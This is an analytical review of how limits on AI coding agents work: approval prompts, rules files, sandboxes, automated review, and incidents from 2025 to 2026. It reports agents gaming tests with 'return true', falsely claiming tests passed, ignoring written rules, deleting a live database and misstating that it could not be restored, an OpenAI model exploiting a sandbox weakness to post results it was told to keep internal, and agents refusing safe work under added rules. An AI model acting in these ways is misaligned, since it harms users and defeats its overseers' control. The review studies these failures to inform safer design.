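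The airline comparison has a weakness, though, since a person inspected the engine and can lose their licence for doing it badly. If nobody read the code, the executive is relying entirely on tests. This may be reasonable when the tests are good, but then the customer's protection depends on the quality of the tests.

An engineer's signature doesn't guarantee that they understand the code either. Osmani cites a randomised trial by Anthropic in which engineers who had used AI scored 50% on a comprehension quiz, compared with 67% for those who hadn't. Approval from an engineer who doesn't understand the code gives the customer someone to hold responsible, which has some value, but it probably doesn't make the code safer.

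### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues, who work at the AI company Hugging Face, bring these worries together in the strongest form of the case for limits. They divide AI systems into five levels:

- At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next.
- A router lets the model choose between paths that people have written.
- A tool-calling system lets it choose a function and the inputs to that function.
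- A multi-step agent also lets the model decide whether to continue.
- A fully autonomous agent writes new code and runs it.

One argument against building fully autonomous agents has three premises: risks to people grow as they hand over more control; an agent that can run any code it writes may get around the limits people set; and full autonomy has no clear benefit, while semi-autonomous systems offer a better balance of benefit and risk.

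To support the first premise, Mitchell and colleagues collected descriptions of agents from research, marketing, surveys and news. They assessed how autonomy affects 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. They identify only increasing risk as autonomy grows for nine of these values, and both risks and opportunities for the other five, which include efficiency and equity.

These are the researchers' own judgements, unsupported by experiments. They are also in slight tension with the third premise, because the researchers accept that each higher level can help users more. However, one of the paper's points about safety is persuasive. Operations that look safe one at a time can combine into something harmful, and a permission prompt about a single action wouldn't reveal that.

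The bigger difficulty is that the paper defines "fully autonomous" in two ways. In its list of levels, the model only has to create and run new code, which Claude Code and Codex do every day. By that definition, the paper opposes nearly every coding agent on sale. Elsewhere, the paper says the agent must do this "beyond predefined constraints". An agent that can write any code inside a firm sandbox would then be acceptable, and the paper's conclusion would be close to the enforcement reading.

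Some supporters of artificial general intelligence, AI that could match human abilities across most tasks, expect it to be fully autonomous and hope it will help with problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control even over such a system. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) also argues against full autonomy.

The best-known type of reply is that the paper offers a false choice. In *Bounded Autonomy*, van Schalkwyk argues that it treats full autonomy and human control as the only options. He points to nuclear power plant operators, who have considerable freedom within strict procedures and technical limits. Society limits their freedom because they can make mistakes, and he thinks it should treat agents the same way.

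Van Schalkwyk's criticism does not apply to Mitchell and colleagues, who recommend the middle ground he describes. He runs XMPro, a company that sells agent systems to industry, and he agrees with their paper that unbounded autonomy creates unbounded risk. His reply to the case against full autonomy also defends explicit constraints, since he wants software limits that agents cannot break and people who can see what an agent is doing and stop it.

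Van Schalkwyk and Mitchell's group do disagree on one point, which is how reliable constraints are. Van Schalkwyk compares his constraints to the safety interlocks on industrial machines, which work regardless of anyone's decisions. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent might design a way around a guardrail, or that a badly specified guardrail might cause new trouble. Which of them is right depends on the constraint. A command rule doesn't work like an interlock if an agent can evade it by rewording the command, but an agent can't use a database password it has never had.

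### What approval costs

The most common argument against a particular limit is that requiring approval for every action removes most of the gain in speed and adds little safety. Agents are valuable largely because they keep working while the user does something else, which they can't do if they must stop for permission each time. Approval fatigue also makes users less likely to catch a problem at any given prompt.

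On this basis, Anthropic advised in February against rules that would make people approve every action an agent takes, because such rules would add friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits". It said regulators should instead ask whether people are in a position to monitor an agent and intervene.

It is hard to say how much requiring approval slows work down. Anthropic reports about 25% more pull requests among auto mode users, but doesn't explain how it chose the comparison group or whether it accounted for differences between the groups.

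Self-selection could explain the whole gap. Suppose heavy users of agents ship ten pull requests a week and light users ship five, whichever mode they use. If heavy users make up 60% of the people in auto mode and 28% of everyone else, auto mode users average 8 pull requests a week and everyone else averages 6.4. That is a 25% difference, even though auto mode has no effect on output in this example. It is plausible that heavy users choose auto mode more often, because they have the most permission prompts to avoid.

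The number of merged pull requests could rise sharply with agent use in general. Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code's impact with contribution metrics* reports that merged pull requests per engineer per day rose by 67% inside the company as more staff used Claude Code. The announcement calls pull requests an incomplete measure of speed but a close proxy for what teams care about. The count doesn't measure quality, and extra pull requests may only lengthen the queue for reviewers.

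Anthropic could now run a better test, because many users switched without choosing to when it changed the default in August. It could compare their output before and after the change, using customers who kept the old default for longer as a control group. Some increase in output seems likely because waiting for approval takes time, but the 25% figure can't show how large it is.

The best reply is that this argument applies to frequent prompts but not to occasional ones. A developer who sees two prompts a day may well read both. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer named Kai who uses auto mode for all his coding, often in three or four sessions at once. But when Claude reviews a pull request on his behalf, he checks and approves its actions himself, because that work affects other teams.

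### Rules and judgement

An analyst at the research firm Forrester defends limits by comparing agents with employees. Companies don't let staff work without controls, accountability or supervision, and the analyst sees no reason to treat agents differently. But companies don't write a rule for every situation. They hire people with good judgement and rely on it where no rule applies, and some researchers think agents need good judgement too.

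Bansal (2026), in *Philosophical Dispositions as Behavioral Constraints for AI-Assisted Code Review*, argues as follows:

1. Fixed rules, such as permission lists and sandboxes, deal well with the cases their authors predicted but fail on new ones.
2. Adding more rules creates conflicts between them.
3. A person of good character can act well in a new situation because a few principles guide them.
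4. So agents should get something like character, which Bansal calls a disposition.

Bansal, who works at Salesforce, tested this on code review by prompting a model to examine each change from four points of view. A Cynic asks what the code could do without, and a Skeptic asks how well the evidence supports it. A logician in the Indian Nyāya tradition checks the reasoning, and a Confucian checks whether names match what things do.

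In one case, a developer renamed some resources on a live system. A generic AI review accepted the change and suggested updating the documentation. Although the model had no rule about renaming, the Nyāya review flagged that nothing moved the live system to the new names, so existing references would break.

Across 50 pull requests, the system caught 46% of the problems that human reviewers had raised. The same model also reviewed 34 of these pull requests with an ordinary prompt, and 51% of the system's findings on them did not appear in those reviews. Bansal classified the results himself and judged that none of the 601 findings was a false alarm. He acknowledges that a second rater might disagree, and says the system should supplement human review rather than replace it.

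The study shows that the right prompt can change what a model notices. It doesn't test whether character works better than rules, because Bansal compared his dispositions with a generic prompt. He also defines each disposition mainly by what it must refuse to do, such as endorsing a claim without stating how credible it is. Those refusals are themselves rules, given to the model as instructions. Some of the model's failures even suggest that rules would help, since 34% of the problems it missed involved codebase conventions, which a team could write down.

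An agent that can act needs better judgement than a reviewer that only comments on code, because the reviewer cannot damage anything. An attacker who misleads the model also corrupts its judgement.

Still, the first premise holds for rules that list forbidden commands, since nobody can list them all.

Bansal puts sandboxes in the same category, but a sandbox does not need a list of bans, because it limits what any command can reach. The objection is therefore a reason to prefer broad boundaries to long lists of bans, and to let agents use their judgement within those boundaries.

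### The deployment overhang

Another argument against tight limits is that models can already do more than people let them. Anthropic calls this gap a "deployment overhang". If this gap exists, some limits stop agents from doing useful work they could do well.

Anthropic's evidence came from how long Claude Code works before it stops. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Because the rise was smooth across model releases, Anthropic inferred that users were also learning to trust models they already had. Inside the company, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025 while staff intervened less.

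Anthropic compared these times with an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic warned that the two measures aren't directly comparable. METR measures tasks by how long they would take a human, and an agent might finish them in far less time. METR also tests models in an idealised setting, without real consequences.

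The 50% success rate matters even more. Suppose the risk of failure is the same for each minute of human work that a task contains. A model that completes half of five-hour tasks would complete about 87% of one-hour tasks, and would reach 99% only on tasks that take a person about four minutes. This calculation uses the same compounding formula as before, so it also ignores the correction of errors. Still, a user who needs dependable results may have good reason to delegate much less than five hours of work.

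Models have improved since then, so the gap may have grown. The best reply is that finishing a task and staying within safe bounds are different abilities, however large the gap is. A gap in capability is a reason to give agents longer tasks, and a developer can do that without giving them the password to a live system.

Anthropic recommended that developers train models to recognise when they are unsure, and that products make it easier for people to see what an agent is doing and redirect it. It didn't conclude that limits should be removed.

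### StrongDM's software factory

The clearest dissent comes from StrongDM, which makes software that controls who can access a company's systems. In July 2025 McCarthy and two colleagues started a team there under a charter that people should not touch the code. In February 2026 he published the team's two rules, that humans must not write code and must not review it. He added that a team spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on AI models has room for improvement.

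The team soon learned why people review code, because its agents, when told to make tests pass, sometimes wrote `return true`, which makes a program report success without doing any work. Adding more tests didn't solve the problem. An agent that can edit the tests can change them to fit bad code, and even one that can only read them can write code that does only what the tests check.

StrongDM replaced review with three things:

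- **Specifications** describe what the software should do, and the agents work from them.
- **Scenarios** describe how a user would get something done with the software from start to finish. The team often stores them outside the codebase, where the coding agents can't see them. Researchers hold back some data in the same way when they train a model, so that they can test it on examples it hasn't memorised.
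- **Simulated services** imitate the outside products that the software connects to, including Slack, Jira and Google Drive. The team calls the collection its Digital Twin Universe.

Another model then judges the results. StrongDM measures "satisfaction", the share of observed runs through the scenarios that would probably satisfy the user, instead of the pass or fail of a conventional test.

The simulated services make this practical. In *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, Willison (2026) explains that the team gave its agents a service's public documentation and had them build a working imitation. To keep the copies accurate, the team aimed for full compatibility with the software libraries developers already use to connect to the real service. The team can now run thousands of scenarios an hour, including failures that would be dangerous to cause in a live system.

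Willison visited the team in October 2025, when it was three months old, and saw working demonstrations. He was impressed, though he found it notable that anyone would build security software from unreviewed code. He also finds the approach far less interesting at $20,000 a month per engineer, because only a very profitable product could support that cost. In many places that money would pay for another engineer to read the code.

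Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* argues that when similar models write software and judge it, they may share blind spots that more test scenarios won't necessarily reveal. A human tester is useful partly because they make different assumptions from the person who wrote the code. The paper also cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. Agents that aim for a high satisfaction score may learn to write software that satisfies the judging model instead of the user.

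StrongDM has a partial answer to the critique. Hiding the scenarios makes it harder to write code just for them, and according to the critique, people curate them, which brings in some human assumptions. But the scenarios include only dangers that people think of. If nobody writes one in which a dismissed employee tries an old password, the software could score highly and still let that person in.

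The rest of the Stanford critique concerns what happens after a failure. Nobody has settled whether the engineers, the model's developer or the seller would be liable for a fault in code that no person saw. A customer who learns how the software was made has no standard for judging whether its satisfaction score is good enough. The contracts still use disclaimers written for software made by people. If engineers stop reading code, they may lose the skill to find the fault. Agents' code may turn out better than people's, according to the critique, but the danger is that nobody will know why it failed.

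Horthy's experience gives that last worry some support. Osmani recounts that Horthy ran an automated factory for about four months in which nobody read the code, and that finding what had gone wrong took painstaking manual debugging. Osmani concludes that agents' code can go unread only where a check is easy to run, frequent and hard to fake. He would keep a person reading any code where a mistake has serious consequences, such as login systems. StrongDM's product manages access, so it seems to belong in that category.

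This is one failure, reported second-hand, and StrongDM may have better checks than Horthy did. However, McCarthy publishes no defect rate and no comparison with reviewed code. His account shows that a small team can build software this way, but not whether it is as safe as it would have been with human review.

McCarthy urges builders to find and remove the "habits, conventions, and constraints" of older software development, but his team removed some constraints and added others. It rejects any requirement that people approve the agents' actions, and nobody reads the code. However, the agents must meet a specification and pass scenarios that they can't see or edit. Testing against copies of the real services also keeps mistakes away from the services themselves, much as a sandbox would.

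These limits apply mostly to the product, and McCarthy doesn't say what the agents may do while they build it. If the shop's developer adopted his method with a simulated database, the tests would empty only the copy, but nothing in the method would stop an agent from using the live password if the developer left it accessible. So StrongDM satisfies the minimal reading, but whether it satisfies the enforcement reading depends on access controls that McCarthy doesn't describe.

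### Agents that pay their own bills

A few builders go further than StrongDM and want agents that don't depend on a person at all. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) define these in *Self-Sovereign Agent* as AI systems that can pay for and extend their own operation without human involvement. They analyse the idea without promoting it, and consider it an emerging prospect that still faces technical barriers.

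Its most prominent promoter is Sigil Wen, whose open-source agent Automaton pays for its computing from a cryptocurrency wallet. An agent stops running when its money runs out, but if it earns enough it can fund copies of itself. According to TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), based on an interview with Wen, thousands of agents were running in February and trying to earn money from prediction markets and online software.

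Wen presents this as a safety measure. He expects agents to outnumber people eventually as the cost of running models falls. If that happens, he would rather people develop autonomous agents openly than in private, presumably so that outsiders can study them. This is a serious argument if the premise is right, because researchers can learn more from failures they can see, and thousands of small agents with little money are a fairly low-risk place to start.

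Watching an agent doesn't give anyone the power to stop it. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate* reports a warning from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, that giving AI more autonomy without strong human alignment could increase risk across the whole system. COAI Research's *Position* describes Automaton as a step towards gradual disempowerment, in which people lose control little by little.

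Supporters also argue that whoever runs a centrally controlled AI system can change it or turn it against its users. The forum post *Ode to tunnel vision* quotes research on agents that hold their own cryptographic keys on tamper-resistant systems. This reduces the control any central party has, so users don't have to trust an owner. But the same protection may also stop an honest owner from correcting a mistake, and it doesn't make the agent's own decisions trustworthy.

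Even these builders set limits. Automaton has a written constitution of three ranked laws, the first of which forbids it to harm anyone. The agent can't edit this text, the software restricts how fast the agent can modify itself, and the agent's creator may audit every change. EigenCloud's *From wallet to company*, which also argues for agents that own property, proposes giving each agent an identity that certifies the code it runs and its permissions.

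Automaton therefore satisfies the minimal reading, and its protected files and rate limits are enforced constraints. But its law against harm is only an instruction, which the model might not follow. Automaton's design could also favor agents that break this law. If some agents earn more by deceiving people, they can pay for more copies of themselves, while agents that obey the law are more likely to run out of money.

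## What experiments show about whether constraints work

Several of these arguments depend on facts that experiments can check, such as how often people refuse dangerous commands and how often models follow written rules.

### The same dangerous commands, shown to people and to a model

To find out how often people approve dangerous requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

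The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the testers and auto mode disagreed, and the other figures in the table can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
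| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Auto mode alone missed 116 commands. The testers, as a second check, would have caught only six of them. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the model's, they would have caught about 16. People apparently tended to miss the same commands as the model, so a person reading prompts may be a poor backup for automated review.

The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomly chose when the dangerous prompt appeared, so some of the drop could be because people who click through 50 prompts were less careful from the start.

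Approval fatigue can't be the whole explanation, however, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even near the start. This suggests that people may not read prompts carefully even if they see fewer of them.

The testers had less reason to be careful than a developer at work, since the code wasn't theirs and they had no customer orders to lose. The rate for someone responsible for a live database is probably higher than 13.6%, but the study can't show how much higher.

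The 89% figure also needs some caution. A reviewer that blocked every command would score 100%, and Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in the same test. It says that about 10% of recent sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, included a block, but not how many of those blocks were mistakes. Willison also points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past auto mode.

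The commands were also clearly dangerous, so the scores don't show whether the testers or auto mode would stop a harmless-looking command such as the shop's `npm test`.

The prompt-injection test that Anthropic commissioned included the same models with auto mode off, a comparison the tester study lacks. Only 0.09% of attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded without auto mode. Auto mode reduced that to zero, but there was little room for improvement. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the success rate fell from 19.03% in Codex's Full Access mode to 5.83% with Auto-review. The reviewing model may not account for all of that drop, because Full Access also lifts the sandbox's limits.

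### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also studied real Claude Code sessions that its safety systems flagged for review between May and June 2026, using only those from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model scored how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 out of 10 meant harm on the level of deleting rows from a production database.

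The agent did something at least that harmful without an explicit request in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was lower in auto mode at every level of severity Anthropic tested.

These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they could differ even if the two modes were equally safe. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 10 of which did serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%. The systems might flag more auto mode sessions if, for example, they treated a blocked command as suspicious. The number of flagged sessions in each mode would help to rule this out, but Anthropic doesn't give it.

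Users had also chosen their own mode, because auto mode was optional at the time. Those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work, or may have written broad allow rules that let most commands through anyway. The comparison is consistent with auto mode being safer, but the tester study is better evidence because both reviewers judged the same commands.

### Rules that users write themselves

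People could decide in advance what an agent may do, when they aren't busy with something else. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 Americans who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions in a day of email, travel and errands. The assigned tasks required 11 of the actions. The other seven, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, were overreach because they went beyond what the participant had asked for.

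Participants in the first group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. Participants in the third group wrote four rules before they began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| Who decided | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Time spent deciding |
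|---|---|---|---|
| The participant, every time | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| A model, which referred some actions to the participant | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| The participant's own rules | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

The rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than requiring approval for every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the model-assisted design, but that difference was not reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

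The rules failed mainly because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask", which left them to decide later. They then approved two thirds of the overreach actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that had to approve every action. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead, participants had approved 133 individually, and only 15 ran because of an "allow" rule. The 16 "never" rules blocked everything they covered.

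It isn't clear why people who had written rules approved more. The most cautious may have chosen "never", leaving less cautious people to answer the prompts. That may explain some of the difference for private information, where 10 of 35 people chose "never". It is a weaker explanation for spending, where 31 of 35 chose "ask" and then approved the lounge pass nearly twice as often as people who had written no rules. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment didn't test this.

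Overreach isn't always harmful. Some participants may have been pleased when the assistant offered to add $12 travel insurance, so approving it wasn't necessarily a mistake. Assignment to the groups was also only partly random, because Yan later recruited extra people for the rules group alone.

A real product would also have to work out which rule applies. The simulation used categories that Yan had checked by hand. When a model had to sort real tools into categories, a "never" rule would have missed 14% of the tools it should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Yan doesn't consider this reliable enough to be a security boundary by itself.

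### How far the two studies agree

In both studies, people often approved actions they had good reason to refuse. They did much better in Yan's, where people asked to approve each action stopped about 60% of the overreach. The prompts may have helped, because they described each action in plain language, with the recipient or the amount of money. Overreach was also common in Yan's study, at seven of the 18 actions, and people tend to look less carefully for something they rarely find. Anthropic's testers had to spot one dangerous command among many harmless ones.

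Automated review easily beat people in Anthropic's test but did slightly worse than them in Yan's, because Yan's model could only allow an action or refer it to the participant. It correctly referred all seven overreach actions, but participants then approved 46% of them. If the model had blocked every action it referred, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also three of the 11 actions that the tasks required.

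In both studies, the model was good at spotting the problem, but people often didn't stop it. The same thing could happen in auto mode, because Claude sometimes responds to a block by asking the user for permission. Anthropic's 89% is based on the reviewing model's first verdict, so it doesn't account for users who would then have said yes.

Neither study supports the part of the approval reading that relies on people checking actions one at a time. Yan's results are more encouraging for a system that rarely asks for approval and explains the consequences when it does, but the experiment changed too many things at once to show that better wording made the difference. Neither study tested whether people catch problems when they review finished code.

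### How often agents follow a context file

Context files are the most common written limit in public projects. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa et al., 2026) is an observational study of whether agents follow them. It compared the instructions in these files with code that agents had already committed to 268 public repositories.

A model extracted instructions whose effects should be visible in the code, such as a rule for naming functions. A second model wrote a small program to check each one. After Voria and colleagues dropped the instructions they couldn't check, 2,053 remained.

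| Agent | Instructions checked | Average compliance |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 1,137 | 66.0% |
| Claude Code | 799 | 52.2% |
| OpenAI Codex | 117 | 51.2% |
| All three | 2,053 | 59.8% |

The average is misleading because agents followed most instructions either always or never. For 54.4% of the instructions, they complied in every relevant commit, and for 37.3% they complied in none. Many instructions had only one or two relevant commits, which makes an all-or-nothing result more likely, but even among those with at least five, 86% were always or never followed. So a developer who sees an agent obey three rules can't assume it will obey a fourth.

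Some of the apparent violations are probably measurement errors. One of the researchers inspected 94 of the checking programs and found that only 67 correctly tested their instruction. The most common fault was to treat an example in the context file as a literal requirement. A program with that fault could report a violation every time, making it look as if the agent always ignored the instruction. Other programs were too lenient and would have made compliance look better than it was. Voria and colleagues can't tell which error was larger.

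The study also can't show what the agents would have done without the file. An agent may name its functions correctly without being told to, because most programmers name them that way. And because the study compares products rather than the models inside them, it can't show whether newer models follow instructions better.

The bigger problem for the question of constraints is that most of these instructions concern how to write code, and only 18 of the 2,053 were about security. An instruction like "Don't touch the live database" wouldn't qualify, because breaking it leaves no trace in the committed code.

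*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tests rules about boundaries more directly, by comparing a rules file with a gate enforced by software. The agents seldom tried to cross the boundaries. When the gate was active, they tried in 5 of 90 steps, and the gate stopped every attempt. The same agent made all five. This is what one would expect from an enforced constraint, but five attempts are very few.

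The rules file also lowered Codex CLI's score on hidden tests by a third, while the scores of the other three agents moved by less than 2.5 percentage points. Codex reported in 11 of its 36 steps that it had finished the task and that all tests passed. The same rules may therefore hurt one agent's performance but not another's.

### Prohibitions and advice

Telling coding agents what to avoid may work better than telling them what to do. *AGENTGUARD* (Dai and Wang, 2026) cites *Guardrails Beat Guidance* (Zhang et al., 2026) as evidence that it consistently does. If so, "don't change the tests to make them pass" should help more than "write good tests".

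Dai and Wang then tested a set of such prohibitions, 15 rules they derived from 461 recorded failures by coding agents. Each rule specifies when it applies, what the agent must not do, any exceptions, and what to do instead. For example, when a test exposes a bug, the agent must not change the test to hide the bug unless the task is to correct the test. Instead, it should fix the code and rerun the test.

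Claude Code, running the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, attempted 100 tasks that hadn't been used to develop the rules. Each task contained one step designed to cause trouble, such as an unsafe request, a missing file or an ambiguous instruction. The agent attempted each task three times with the rules and three times without.

| Result | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Agent did something it shouldn't have | 69.0% | 26.7% |
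| Agent handled the troublesome step correctly | 25.0% | 62.7% |
| Agent refused or abandoned legitimate work | 0% | 19.3% |
| Agent completed all the legitimate work | 49.0% | 42.0% |
| Fully successful run | 21.7% | 35.0% |

This is good evidence that written rules can change an agent's behaviour. Three people reviewed every run, and their initial judgements agreed closely, although they could see which runs had used the rules. The rules added only 2.5% to the average cost of a run.

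But the rules were only instructions, and the agent still did something wrong in more than a quarter of the runs. Dai and Wang's rules also combine a prohibition with advice about what to do instead, so their experiment doesn't show which part helped.

### When a limit blocks legitimate work

In 58 of 300 runs with these rules, the agent refused work that it could safely have done, sometimes giving up on a whole task when only one step was unsafe. It never refused safe work without the rules. The share of legitimate work it completed fell from 49% to 42% under the rules, a difference small enough to be chance.

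Whether this is a good trade depends on what the agent might have done without the rules. A developer can repeat a request after an unnecessary refusal, but may not be able to recover a deleted table. However, every task in the experiment contained a trap. Most everyday tasks don't, so the rules would prevent fewer mistakes in ordinary use. Refusals might also become rarer if the traps triggered them, but the experiment included no ordinary tasks to test this.

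Limits can also cause accidents. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026), one developer's record of 118 agent failures, describes a timer the developer set up to stop agents from editing out-of-date files. It regularly fetched the latest version of the code, even while agents were in the middle of their work. A single developer's experience can't show how common such accidents are, but it is a reason to test a guardrail before relying on it.

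### Marking which files an agent may edit

More precise limits might block less legitimate work. Eun, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried such limits, which they call "boundary contracts", in *Toward Bounding Coding-Agent Autonomy in Software Maintenance*. Before the agent starts a task, a contract lists which files it may edit, which it may only read, which it must leave alone, and which it will probably need to change. The contract doesn't specify how to write the code.

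In one experiment, a coding agent based on Codex attempted each of 40 maintenance tasks in a large company's software twice, once with a contract and once without. With contracts, fully acceptable results rose from 9 to 18, unnecessary edits fell from 56 to 22, and missed necessary edits fell from 62 to 34.

A contract helps both by limiting the agent and by showing it where to look, which makes the result hard to interpret. To separate the two effects, Eun and colleagues examined the 21 tasks in which the agent had edited at least one of the same files both times. Unnecessary edits still fell from 29 to 9, and acceptable results rose from 7 to 11. The contracts therefore seem to do more than point to the right file, though the agent could still have used them to find the other files it needed.

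Eun and colleagues call this a pilot. They ran each task only once per condition and judged the changes by reading them, without running the full test suite. Nothing enforced the contracts. Some were so narrow that they left out something the agent needed, and the agent failed. If software had enforced those contracts, an agent that noticed the mistake could not have worked around it.

In the shop, a contract could include an instruction to read the database settings without changing them. That instruction wouldn't keep the tests from emptying the live tables, because running the tests doesn't require editing any file.

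### Limits that change with experience

All these limits stay the same however well the agent behaves. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) describes a coding agent whose limits change. Hedwig starts with firm rules, such as never writing to a certain folder, and software outside the model enforces them. For everything else, a small statistical model scores each proposed action, using features such as the size of the change and how often the developer has approved or refused similar actions. Hedwig goes ahead if the score is high, goes ahead but flags the action for later if it is in the middle, and stops to ask if it is low. Each decision by the developer adjusts the scoring.

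The researchers compared Hedwig with Claude Code on two small programming tasks with 11 changes in total. They trained Hedwig on the invented decisions of a cautious developer and gave Claude Code a CLAUDE.md file with the same preferences. A separate model judged that this developer would want to be asked about four of the changes.

Hedwig asked for approval of all four changes, and of two others. Claude Code asked about two and made the other two without asking, even though its file required approval for such changes. Claude Code did better for a developer who preferred not to be interrupted, because it never asked, while Hedwig asked four times unnecessarily.

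Shukla and colleagues describe the comparison as illustrative. They ran it once, with no real developers, and didn't count Claude Code's ordinary permission prompts. The comparison is another case of an agent ignoring a written rule, but it can't show that learned limits are safer.

The tester study suggests a risk in learning from approvals. If developers approve most dangerous commands without noticing the danger, a system like Hedwig could treat those approvals as permission to stop asking. Hedwig's firm rules partly guard against this, and developers can withdraw trust from one part of a project without resetting the rest. But the scoring doesn't yet account for whether an action can be undone, which would matter most to the shop's developer.

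### What nobody has tested

Automated review is the best-tested constraint. In trials that its vendor ran or commissioned, it caught most of the clearly dangerous commands. Experiments also support using written rules to make mistakes less frequent, but not relying on them to prevent mistakes altogether.

These experiments have rarely included sandboxes or withheld passwords, the limits that the enforcement reading depends on most. The case for these limits rests on how they work, which can be established without a trial. But people also assume that developers will put the boundary in the right place, leave it switched on, and still get their work done. A trial could test this by giving some developers a strict sandbox and others the usual prompts, then counting the accidents and the people who turned the sandbox off.

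Developers trust human review of finished code more than any other check, but its effectiveness, too, is mostly assumed. None of these experiments measured how many reviewers would notice a dangerous change hidden in a pull request.

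## What incidents show

Five incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 are documented well enough to show which limits an agent faced, which failed and what the firm changed afterwards. Two happened in ordinary software work and three inside OpenAI.

### Replit's agent and the live database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent from Replit, a browser-based platform for building software. The agent deleted his live database even though he had declared a code freeze, which bars all changes to the code. According to SFist (2025), it had also ignored an instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing."

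Both limits were instructions, and no enforced constraint kept the agent away from the live data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged that an agent working in development had deleted data from production, which he said "should never be possible." The online shop's developer could have the same accident even if "don't touch the live database" were written at the top of CLAUDE.md.

Masad announced automatic separation of development and live databases, better ways to roll back changes, and a "planning-only" mode that lets users work with the agent without risking live code (Fortune, 2025). The separation matters most because it doesn't depend on the agent remembering anything.

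The agent told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but in a post that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin reported that the rollback worked. The agent also wrote that it had "panicked". This explains little, because a model can give a plausible reason after the fact whether or not it describes what happened, so nobody outside Replit knows why the agent ran the command.

### Amazon's Kiro agent

The second case is disputed. The Financial Times reported that in mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, let the company's Kiro agent fix a problem in a live system. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which caused a 13-hour interruption. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes that the newspaper relied on four unnamed people and that Amazon never published its internal report.

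Amazon blames "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It says the interruption affected one cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers contacted it about the problem. It also denies the newspaper's report of a second outage. The Stack quotes Amazon as saying the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected".

The two sides disagree more about blame than about limits. An access role is an enforced constraint, and this one allowed more than Amazon intended. Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, or with a person typing commands. The role's permissions would have allowed that, but an ordinary tool deletes an environment only when somebody tells it to. In the Financial Times' account, the agent itself chose deletion as the fix. A role that is safe enough for an experienced engineer may therefore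 be too broad for an agent that inherits it.

Amazon says that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, according to Particle.news' *AWS Rebuts Report That AI Agent Kiro Caused 13-Hour Outage*. If so, either someone approved the deletion or someone had turned the prompts off, but it is unclear from public accounts which happened. The accounts also conflict on whether other people had to review the change. Cord Cutters News' *Amazon Reportedly Blames Humans for AI-Made Code That Broke Amazon’s AWS* reports that several people usually sign off, but that excess permissions bypassed this step. The Decoder reports that AWS had no mandatory peer review until after the incident.

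Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production, which fits the interpretation that focuses on approval. The Stack points out that the company didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an unreleased model that can work alone for very long periods. OpenAI had it attempt a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat. The model instead followed the benchmark's instructions to submit results on GitHub, and spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox that would let it do so. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them.

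In this incident, an instruction failed first, then an enforced constraint. The model followed other text it had read instead of the instruction, as can happen in a prompt injection, though nobody was attacking it. OpenAI quickly closed the pull request, but other entrants had already seen the idea it disclosed, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

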